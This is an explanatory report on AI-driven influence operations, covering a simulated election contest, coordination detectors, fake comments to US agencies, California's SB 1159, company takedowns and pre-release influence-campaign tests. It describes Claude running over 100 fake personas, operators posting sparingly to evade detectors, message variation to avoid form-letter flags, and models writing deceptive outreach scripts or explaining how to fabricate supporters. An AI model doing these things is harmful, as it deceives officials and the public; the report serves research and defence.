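Researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) built a much larger test environment for a student competition. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes how 108 teams from 18 Australian universities spent four weeks trying to influence an election in an invented country. The voters were 4,000 AI agents on a simulated social network. Each team worked for one of the two candidates and could run up to 40 bots, which could not vote.

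The bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the platform. According to UNSW's *Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect* (2025), the teams shifted the result by almost two percentage points. The organisers programmed the rules for how voters changed their opinions, so this figure is weak evidence of how real voters would react.

The competition is also weak evidence about detection. Of the 69 players who later answered a question about it, 40% believed they could tell other teams' bots from the simulated citizens, 27% said they had difficulty, and the rest were neutral. Nobody tested whether the players were right. The bots and the simulated citizens were also both AI agents, so the answers don't show whether players could tell machines from people. Vassar and colleagues propose adding a phase in which teams try to detect and stop the bots.

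Most teams chose volume over subtlety because the scoring rewarded engagement. Even if every team had used all 40 bots, each bot would have averaged about 58 posts a day. The campaigns that were hard to find in the Telegram data published one campaign post per channel per day, so a detector that caught the students' bots might miss an operator who posts less often.

A campaign that posts rarely to avoid detection may have less influence. In debates simulated by He, Shen and colleagues for *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), 80 AI agents clearly shifted the opinions of 200 simulated people when they posted in every round, but had almost no effect when they posted in every eighth round. Visibility could make up for small numbers, however. In a group of 50 simulated people, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised opposition to abortion from 10% to 43%. If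 these results hold for real people, an operator who can get a few posts in front of a large audience may not need a crowd big enough to detect.

### Errors against genuine movements

Members of trade unions, fan clubs and protest movements may post the same slogan at the same time because an organiser openly asked them to. People can also synchronise without an organiser, and Di Marco and colleagues give viral trends and memes as examples. They describe the accounts in their UK data as coordinated rather than inauthentic because they could not tell from the data whether the accounts were genuine. Identifying coordinated inauthentic behaviour therefore requires separate evidence of deception about who is behind the accounts, in addition to evidence of coordination.

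In the Telegram tests, the meaning detector could find 80% of the fake channels in the campaigns with four posts a day while wrongly flagging at most 0.3% of real ones. To find 80% in the quiet campaign whose channels each used their own voice, it had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. With 10 fake channels and 195 real ones, it would flag 8 channels correctly and about 32 wrongly.

The error rate also varied by political group. At that threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian ones, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. By contrast, during the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, the detector that compares wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but they show that changing the detector can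 change which side is flagged more often. Channels that relay the same news agencies were especially likely to look coordinated.

When a campaign succeeds, a detector can also flag innocent accounts. In the simulated Telegram, about 15 innocent channels began repeating a fictional story after some of them had seen it, and the detector flagged many of these channels too. Real people who come to believe a false story would similarly start to resemble those who planted it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest separating the two groups using evidence other than content, such as each account's history and who influenced whom.

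Better comparison groups would help measure these errors. The archive of state-backed campaigns that Di Marco and colleagues used includes ordinary accounts that posted the same hashtags at around the same time, which is a fairer baseline than random users. But the archive's compilers chose ordinary accounts with no link to coordinated activity. This excludes members of genuine organised movements, whom a coordination detector is most likely to flag wrongly.

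### Privacy and access to data

Finding coordination requires records of what many people do over time, and most of those people are innocent. Posting times, connections and political opinions can reveal a lot about a person, even if every post is public. Antonakaki and Ioannidis limited this risk in the Telegram study by collecting only public channels, storing nothing about subscribers and releasing message identifiers instead of the texts. Without subscriber data, the study cannot show whether fake subscribers were coordinating. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also warn that somebody could use coordination detectors against legitimate communities, and advise against acting on the results without human review.

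Platforms can combine public posts with private information, such as the devices and internet connections behind each account. Outside researchers usually lack that private information, and they have also lost access to much of the public data. Antonakaki and Ioannidis chose Telegram and Reddit for their study of political narratives partly because X had restricted access. Reddit's public search did not reliably return posts older than about six months. It returned nothing for four of the six events, so the study had only Telegram data for those four and could not compare platforms.

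Even the older Twitter data is incomplete. It linked every retweet to the original author, so when someone passed on a post that a friend had retweeted, it omitted the friend's role. Di Marco and colleagues had to guess each post's path from who followed whom.

Telegram publishes no data about the campaigns it removes. Some other platforms do, but their archives contain only the campaigns they caught. A detector could score very well on these archives and still miss the campaigns that the platforms miss.

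## Generated comments sent to public agencies

A public agency receives all the comments on a proposal, so it is well placed to compare them. It also has good reason to check who sent them, because comments can affect its decisions.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency that wants to make a rule must publish its proposal, let interested people comment, and consider their comments before it publishes the final rule with its reasons. The agency can go against most of the comments. State and local bodies have their own rules for public comment. In California, for example, local boards must let the public speak at regular meetings.

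Variety matters because courts expect federal agencies to respond to significant comments. A thousand copies of one letter raise the same points as a single copy, whereas a thousand different letters might raise dozens of points that the agency has to answer. Commenters' words can also end up in the rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments on federal proposals and used language models to match commenters' points to the final rules. The rule used the commenter's wording in 26% of matches where the agency had added the provision and 10.8% where it had modified the provision. Similar wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, and a hand check of 70 such cases confirmed only 80%.

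The number of comments may matter more to elected officials and local boards, who can take a large number as a sign of what the public wants.

### Fake comments in 2017 and 2019

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021). The broadband industry had funded a $4.2 million campaign for repeal, which hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of these firms "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the Attorney General's report (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). They produced 8.5 million fake comments, although there was no evidence that the internet providers knew about the fraud (Today's General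 Counsel, *AG Report*, 2021). A single college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million fake comments opposing repeal (The Daily Beast, *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*).

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes a campaign of 1.3 million comments built from interchangeable phrases, which did not require a language model. A sentence with eight parts and three options for each part has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ versions, but they all share the same structure, which is how researchers later recognised them. The paper also cites an estimate that more than 21 million comments came from such templates. This is higher than the Attorney General's count of fakes, but a templated comment isn't necessarily fake, since a real person can agree to send a form letter.

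In October 2019, Weiss tested whether generated text would be harder to recognise. He used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss submitted 1,001 of them to the federal website, where they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments received. Some made arguments similar to those that had led courts to block similar plans, and others contained invented stories about illness or paperwork. When the comment period ended, Weiss withdrew all the generated comments and identified them to the agency.

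Weiss tested whether people could recognise the generated comments, using 108 readers who had passed a screening test with more obvious examples. Each judged 20 comments, and on average they were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. But Weiss had picked the comments by hand from about 2,000, rejecting roughly half as incoherent or irrelevant, so the result reflects human selection as well as the output of an old, small model.

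The readers also judged one comment at a time. An agency comparing all 1,001 might have noticed repeated sentences, since two of the few dozen examples that Weiss published begin with the same one. But repetition would not have proved that the comments were generated, because real people who use an advocacy group's template also share sentences.

### The South Coast campaign

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025, its board considered rules that would use sales targets and fees on gas appliances to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the June vote, it received more than 20,000 messages opposing them. Its agenda items typically attract no more than a handful, according to Government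 Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

The messages came through CiviClick, which has called itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database.

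The Los Angeles Times initially suggested that CiviClick had used AI to produce the messages. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Clevinger has since denied this but confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages.

The agency's staff had other reasons to be suspicious. One message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they knew about the messages. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

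### What five replies can show

The 60% figure, three out of five replies, does not establish what share of the 20,000 messages were false, because 167 people did not reply. If all 167 had agreed to their messages, only 3 of the 172 messages (1.7%) were sent without the person's knowledge. If none of them had agreed, 170 (98.8%) were.

Even if the five replies were a random sample, they would narrow this range only to about 15% to 95%, and they probably weren't random. Someone who had never heard of the rules might ignore an email from an air-quality agency, or might be angry enough to answer it. The result also depends on how the staff chose the 172 names, since picking the most suspicious messages would exaggerate the problem.

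Three people denied knowing about messages sent in their names, which is reason enough to investigate. Their replies don't indicate whether AI wrote the messages. The agency considers the result inconclusive, but some descriptions of it have been less careful. A coalition of Californian local governments told legislators that "many" of the people contacted were unaware of the messages, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). A random sample of 100 senders would be enough to estimate the share who were unaware to within about 10 percentage points, if they all replied.

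The campaign's effect on the decision is also uncertain. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, so two members changing sides would have reversed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said the platform had made "the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article and had an interest in taking credit. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules, and from a federal prosecutor who had warned of a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

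### The Bay Area and North Carolina

In the Bay Area, a campaign by an industry group called the Common Sense Coalition sent emails directly to members of the regional air district's board. The emails asked for studies of the rules' economic effects, which the law already requires the district to carry out. The coalition used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) reports that a watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten were sent without the named person's consent. Sierra Club supports stricter air-quality rules, but if these figures are right, at least 12% of the emails obtained were unauthorized. This is stronger evidence of widespread misuse than the South Coast replies, which showed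 a minimum of 1.7%.

The North Carolina campaign used CiviClick to support a gas pipeline expansion by the energy company Williams. In *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, Soraghan (2025) reports that the seven commissioners of Forsyth County received 1,000 to 1,500 nearly identical emails, by one commissioner's count. When two commissioners replied to some of the emails, the supposed senders said they had not written them.

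Williams gave conflicting explanations. One representative said that residents had sent the emails themselves through a web page and could check the text first. Another told the commissioners that people had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure", and did not confirm that each had agreed to this particular message. If the second account is right, some people had agreed to support a cause without seeing what would go out in their names, and they could truthfully deny having written an email even though nobody had stolen their identity. This may also explain some of the South Coast denials.

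The emails appear to have backfired. The commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, voted unanimously for a resolution urging federal officials to refuse the project a permit unless its safety and environmental problems were resolved. One of them, Dan Besse, told Carolina Political Review that he had not been confident of getting even four votes (*A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired*, 2025). The commissioners had other objections to the pipeline, but the chairman said the campaign had made them doubt what else the company was telling them.

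### Generated wording and stolen identity

Whether AI wrote a comment and whether the named person agreed to it are separate questions, but people often report evidence about one as evidence about the other.

| Case | Did a language model write the comments? | Did the named senders agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | No sign of it; many came from templates | Nearly 18 million comments were fake |
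| Idaho Medicaid, 2019 | Yes | There were no real senders |
| South Coast, 2025 | CiviClick denies it | Of five who replied, two did and three did not |
| Bay Area, 2025 | Not established | At least ten did not |
| North Carolina, 2025 | Not established | Several said they did not |

An AI detector can help only with the first question, and identity checks only with the second. If generated comments are rare, many of the comments a detector flags will have been written by people.

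### Calls for prosecution and SB 1159

US prosecutors can reach the companies in these cases more easily than the foreign governments behind some influence operations. In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's Attorney General and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast campaign, but Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun. Twenty-two state and local officials also called for an investigation of both California campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*.

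California's legislators responded with a new law, SB 1159, which state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February. It passed the Senate by 38 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 0, as LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records, and the governor signed it on 30 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), has three main parts:

- AI systems do not count as persons or members of the public under the state's main laws on open government, rulemaking and environmental review.
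- Nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted or appeared before a government agency.
- People may still use AI to help them take part, as long as they do so about as often as an ordinary person would.

The ban on false representation applies only when someone uses AI, so it would not have covered the template comments of 2017. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not cover the South Coast messages either, although other laws against fraud might.

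SB 1159 also lets agencies check for AI using tools that developers must provide under an earlier state law. But according to the Assembly committee, that law requires the tools to recognise images, audio and video, so they may not help much with emails. The committee also found it "not entirely clear" what effect the bill would have, because no agency was treating AI systems as people.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials had no clear criteria for deciding whether a comment came from a person and could not tell accurately without intruding on people's privacy. An official might also dismiss a genuine comment or records request by declaring that AI had sent it. After these objections, the legislature added an exception for personal use. It protects people who use AI to write but doesn't specify how they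 would prove that they are real people.

### Verifying who sent a comment

According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the South Coast agency is considering a secure comment portal that might require human verification for every submission. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. These make bulk submissions harder but don't prove that the person submitting a comment is the person named in it. Asking the named person to confirm the comment would address stolen identities more directly, if the agency had a reliable way to reach them.

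Stricter checks also discourage genuine commenters. Californians can currently speak at local meetings under an alias, which may matter to someone criticising an employer or a landlord. Kelly Hickler, a planner who helped write a guide to online and in-person commenting, warns that people may stay away if they fear a data leak. She suggests asking for a minor detail, such as a postcode, though that is easy to fake. Another planning specialist, Nader Afzalan, suggests verifying people and then letting them comment anonymously.

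Agencies could also rely less on written comments. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, recommends more public hearings and surveys of people known to have used government services. A survey can be more representative than written comments even when every comment is genuine. If all 20,000 South Coast messages had come from different residents expressing their real views, the senders would still have made up only about 0.1% of the district's population, and they would not have been a random sample.

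### Do these tools help people take part?

Klink says his campaign informed people about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to "voice their concerns directly to board members". Well-funded organisations already have lawyers to write their comments, so software that helps everyone else could make the process fairer. The Assembly committee points out that AI may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. It also describes Objector, a British service that finds grounds for opposing a planning application and drafts the letters. Its founders built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours on their own planning dispute.

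Cabaldon objects that officials can tell how much people care from the effort of commenting, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero. The concern is reasonable, but effort is an imperfect measure because it also depends on a person's free time and education.

The benefit depends partly on whether the person or the model supplies the argument. When Spangher and colleagues asked models how proposed rules should change, only 18% to 30% of the feedback matched points from real comments. It was more general than human comments and lacked their citations and personal experience. Feedback from most of the models agreed most often with commenters from government and least often with labour unions, and giving the models personas did not solve the problem. A nurse who describes what happens on her ward and asks a model to tidy the wording still tells the agency something new, but if she asks the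 model what to think about the rule, the agency may get a general comment that reflects other people's priorities.

Even when every sender agrees to the text, varied wording can mislead officials about how the messages originated. According to Carolina Political Review, CiviClick claims its AI message generator makes emails 86% less likely to be flagged as form letters. This may help a supporter's email get read, but it also hides the organiser's role, so officials may mistake one campaign for thousands of people who each decided to write on their own. A campaign with willing supporters could avoid this by naming its organiser in every message.

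## Fake personas found in influence-operation takedowns

The messages sent to California air-quality boards carried the names of real people, so officials could ask them whether they had written the messages. Covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them, often use invented people, so investigators have to look for traces of the operators instead.

In an early case involving AI, the US Justice Department announced in July 2024 that it had seized two web domains that a Russian bot farm had used to register accounts on X. Investigators also searched 968 accounts, many of which posed as Americans. According to the department, the bot farm's software used AI to create the accounts' profiles, and an editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT had organised the software's development.

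### What each investigator can see

Most later cases come from companies. An AI company can read what users type and upload, along with the model's replies. This material may include plans and internal reports that the operators never publish. But the company can't see where the text goes once a user copies it, so its investigators search the web for exact matches. Social media platforms have records of each account's devices, connections and location, but they usually don't know which model wrote a post or what instructions it received.

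The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes an account in the name of Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly an American freelance writer. Public account information on X showed a connection through a "West Asia android app", and on Instagram it gave the location as Iran.

Outside researchers depend on such public traces, and can also check whether a person's claimed history is real. Dr Manuel Godsin's byline appeared on 53 articles, many of them on African news sites. His biography listed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that neither Norway's national research database nor the university's library had any record of him. His photograph matched that of a law student from St Petersburg.

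Investigators also rely on each other's leads. OpenAI began looking into the Godsin articles after a tip from Meta, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes an earlier investigation that started with evidence in one of Meta's threat reports. Two companies' reports on the same operation may therefore not be independent discoveries.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and now investigates influence operations at OpenAI. The scale rates how far an operation has spread:

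- **Category 1:** it stays within one community on one platform.
- **Category 2:** it reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading further on any of them.
- **Category 3:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Category 4:** mainstream news outlets pick it up.
- **Category 5:** a prominent person, such as a politician or celebrity, amplifies it.
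- **Category 6:** it leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The scale doesn't measure how many people saw the content or whether anyone changed their mind. OpenAI's first five cases, published in May 2024, all rated Category 2 or lower, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

### Networks with many accounts

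The known case that most closely resembles a simulated crowd is a commercial operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 and called "influence-as-a-service". It used Anthropic's Claude model to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients. The operation used Claude to write comments in character and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the operation to a group that OpenAI called "A2Z" and had already banned, so the ban had evidently not stopped the group from using another company's model.

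OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a much larger effort, which came to light because a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help polish reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians. The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others and thousands of fake accounts. According to these reports, the local teams had also experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the reports but could not confirm the use of these models.

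In October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. The proposed tactics included posing as foreign residents to send complaints to other politicians. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found posts with one of the hashtags listed in the report. None of the related YouTube videos had more than four views.

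By the user's account, one unit had published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. Some of that engagement may have come from the operation's own accounts. However, engagement is a poor measure of harassment, because a stream of threats can make its target post less or stop posting even if nobody else reads it. The reports claimed that this had happened to some dissidents.

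In August 2026, X reported finding about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 posted about AI and energy. A platform can count accounts on this scale because it runs the system they use. But the total is weak evidence of what AI can do, since people ran large numbers of crude automated accounts long before language models could write convincing posts.

### Short comments in many voices

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first probably belonged to a private company working for provincial governments. Its operators posed as Americans from varied backgrounds and wrote short comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. They also posed as a crowd of Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, to influence what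 one person would say. Their messages encouraged a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the country, to speak about failures of American policy.

The second group criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and often asked ChatGPT for a specific number of comments in a casual tone. One user called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Both groups also used ChatGPT to edit reports about their work. OpenAI does not say how many personas either campaign used. It found that most of the posts received little or no engagement.

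OpenAI has a commercial interest in this case because it needs data centres, and accounts connected to the second group had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data was compromised. The report acknowledges that the operators exploited existing public concerns about energy prices, so their campaign is no reason to think that opposition to data centres is mostly fake.

A user in a group linked to Rybar, the pro-Russian Telegram channel, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular received over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The ratio between the two was about 2,600 to 1 in views and 725 to 1 in followers. Audience size therefore probably explains most of the gap in views, although the tweets were also worded differently and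 two accounts are a very small sample.

This result fits Nimmo's argument that AI can help operators write and translate more content but does not solve their main problem, which is getting it in front of people in a credible way (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024).

### A few invented experts

Some operators have tried to solve that problem by placing articles in news outlets that already have an audience and credibility. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian operation with seven invented journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or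 republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026.

Editors had approved some but not all of these articles. Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper published an opinion column by Hoskins. But his articles on the US site Daily Kos appeared in a community section where anyone can post without review, as NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains. NPR also cites an NBC News finding that another outlet, Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors.

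The operation faced few of the difficulties of simulating a crowd. Each journalist published about one article a month on average, so the operators had plenty of time to check each new article for consistency with earlier ones. Seven journalists with similar opinions would also look less suspicious than 700 commenters, since newspapers expect people who submit articles to hold strong views on their subject.

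The same operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

The October report also covers a Russian operation in Latin America that used real people as part of its disguise. Its operators ran a supposed research organisation, the Social Research Center, apparently through an invented woman, Mia Clark. The centre's local employees seem to have done genuine research without knowing who they worked for, and they produced most of its original content. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, although they also created some fake documents and scripts for audio recordings.

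One of their successes did not require a fake crowd. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators claimed to have emailed Peruvian schools in the name of a regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Many Poles associate Bandera, a nationalist leader, with wartime massacres. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish outlet covered the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who had expressed support for Bandera.

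Another operation used the names of real experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Fortune (2026) found that the institute's site listed a living author without her knowledge, as well as experts who died before the institute was founded. OpenAI said that dozens of articles on the site were falsely attributed. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank.

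### What the cases have in common

| Operation | Known identities or accounts | Main use of the company's AI | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 case | Over 100 personas | Writing comments and deciding when accounts should act | No rating; nothing went viral |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Thousands of accounts, by the user's estimate | Editing internal reports | No rating; mostly low engagement |
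| Data-centre and tariff campaigns | No total available | Short comments, images and work reports | Category 1 |
| Rybar network | At least ten accounts posted its text | Translation and batches of comments | Top of Category 3 |
| Iranian comments | No total available | Batches of comments | Category 2 |
| Iranian articles | Seven journalists | Improving articles and pitches | Category 4 |
| Godsin articles | One academic, plus fake news pages | Articles and social media posts | Low end of Category 4 |
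| Social Research Center | One known invented manager | Internal reports | Category 5 |

In most of these cases, people ran the operation and used AI for particular tasks. Anthropic's case is the main exception, because Claude made many of the decisions about what individual accounts did. Even there, the operation served human clients with their own political aims.

Operators caught in these takedowns used AI surprisingly often to work on their internal reports. This helps investigators, because an operator who asks an AI company's model to polish a report also gives that company a description of the operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russian operators had used AI to save work and that this had helped get them caught.

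The reports are less reliable about whether the operations succeeded. Employees and contractors have an incentive to impress whoever pays them, and the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The operators' claims are therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's own searches, which cover only what remains online.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations and has observed that those placing content in real news outlets tend to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts. The Iranian case supports this, since its articles rated two categories higher than the same operators' comments.

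The scale exaggerates the difference, however, because an operation can reach Category 4 by getting an article into a mainstream news outlet, even if few people read it. For example, one operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically received fewer than ten reactions, comments or shares, and most of its fake comments appeared under its own articles. OpenAI still placed it at the low end of Category 4 because a few regional news sites seem to have published its articles. The Rybar network was rated only Category 3, even though its main Telegram channel had 1.4 million subscribers and one of the tweets written for it was seen over 150,000 times.

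The Category 5 rating is even less useful as a measure of fake crowds because it reflects a politician's response to the story about the Peruvian school, which began with an email. The operation might have qualified for Category 6 if OpenAI had counted the school's event as a concrete action. The rise from Category 2 in 2024 to Category 5 in 2026 isn't evidence that models have become better at simulating people.

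Linvill believes AI did more than save the Iranian operators time. He told NPR that it helped them write authentic-sounding English that legitimate outlets would publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years earlier. That is plausible, but the published cases don't include a similar operation that wrote its articles without AI to compare with this one.

### What takedowns can show about capability

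Investigators can count only the operations they find, and careless operations are easier to catch. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful operations are running, and investigators catch 60% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. They would find 60 careless operations and 5 careful ones, so about 92% of the known cases would be careless, even though careless operations make up only half of the total.

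Known influence operations probably underrepresent operators who hide well, but it is unclear whether they understate or overstate the typical operation's reach. An operation that reaches millions of people is likely to attract journalists and researchers, while one that nobody notices may never be exposed. An AI company could find either kind by examining how people use its models.

Low engagement with fake accounts should also be compared with engagement with genuine new accounts that have few followers, whose posts may receive no replies either. If readers ignore a fake account, that doesn't show that they recognised it as fake or that its writing was unconvincing. The Rybar tweets also suggest that audience size affects engagement more than the writing does.

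Open-weight models create a larger gap in the evidence. An operator can run one privately, so no AI company can see the prompts or close the account. Platforms may still detect coordinated behaviour, and outside researchers may find a false biography, but nobody would see internal reports like those that exposed the Chinese operations. Operators can also use several companies' services. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) found that the marketing operation OpenAI had banned a year earlier had returned and was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

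The campaign against Takaichi is a rare visible case of an operation that went ahead without ChatGPT. The related posts got very little engagement, so avoiding a monitored model did not guarantee success. But platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, according to the user, and OpenAI could find only what remained, so it is impossible to tell how the campaign would have performed if its accounts had stayed up.

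It is also unclear why anyone with access to open-weight models would still use ChatGPT. Operators may find it more convenient, or may consider the risk of detection acceptable for editing a report. OpenAI says it cannot determine why the groups in its June report chose American AI. Those groups may differ from operators who deliberately avoid American AI, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what careful operators do.

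These cases show only the minimum that people can do with AI. The Iranian operation shows that a small group using ChatGPT could get articles by invented journalists into real publications for more than a year. Thousands of comments drew little engagement, but a better-organised group, or a model with control over established accounts, might still succeed. The successes also don't show that AI was necessary, since some of the most effective tactics, such as false credentials and forged emails, existed long before it.

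In principle, investigators could estimate how many operations they have missed by comparing their lists, as biologists do when they catch and mark animals. If an AI company finds $n_1$ operations, a platform finds $n_2$ and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If the AI company found 30, the platform found 40 and 12 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 100. But this assumes the two worked independently. If the AI company had found six of the 12 shared cases only because the platform tipped it off, it would have found 24 on its own, with six in common, and the estimate would rise to 160.

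The method can include operations that use only open-weight models if the platform catches them as often as it catches the rest. Operators who avoid AI companies may also be better at hiding from platforms. If so, even the corrected estimate would be too low.

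## Pre-release tests of whether a model can run an influence campaign

Takedowns show only what investigators found operators doing with a model after its release. A developer can more directly test whether a model can run an influence campaign by giving it a simulated one before release. Anthropic does this and publishes the results in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

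### Testing ability and refusal separately

A developer needs to know both whether a model could run an influence campaign and whether it would agree to. A single test can't distinguish the two, because a model that refuses in its first reply scores the same as one that agrees but can't set up an account. Anthropic therefore has a helpful-only model, a version trained less, or not at all, to refuse harmful requests, attempt the campaign, and separately checks whether the finished model refuses.

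Ability still matters when the finished model refuses, because users sometimes find wording that gets a model to comply, and anyone who obtained a copy could retrain it to stop refusing. The helpful-only score gives an idea of how much help such people might get.

Anthropic also runs these tests without the filters that surround some of its models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable has extra classifiers that can block a request or pass it to an older model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, testing Fable would have made it hard to separate the filters' effect from the model's own behaviour. These classifiers look for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and AI development, so they probably offer little protection against fake grassroots campaigns.

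The finished models refused to run the campaigns, essentially from the first turn. These refusals offer limited reassurance because the test instructions openly broke Anthropic's rules, while the operators in the takedowns often asked for things that looked harmless, such as a batch of casual comments about electricity bills.

Anthropic's tests of election-related requests come closer to this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model declined all 300 harmful requests that were each made in a single message. It also behaved appropriately throughout 91% of 120 longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually pushed for more.

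Some of these requests involved invented people. Opus 5 refused to write tweets reacting to a debate as several fictional personas, on the grounds that they could serve as templates for astroturfing. Mythos 5 wrote voter outreach scripts that appeared to come from local residents, although it acknowledged in its reasoning that this could be deceptive. A later model, Mythos 5.1, kept refusing to invent a list of supporters, but Anthropic found that its refusals described how to make one.

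A model that refused every request for many voices would block research as well as influence campaigns. A researcher running a silicon sample and someone planning to flood a comment thread might both ask for 50 short opinions from 50 described people. The requests may differ only in how the answers are used, which the model doesn't see.

### The original campaign test

Anthropic introduced its influence-campaign evaluation in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary, the evaluation tests whether a model can run a whole campaign against a platform's defences, as well as write content. The model acts as an agent in a simulation, using tools that imitate those of social media platforms, and faces moderation and other obstacles.

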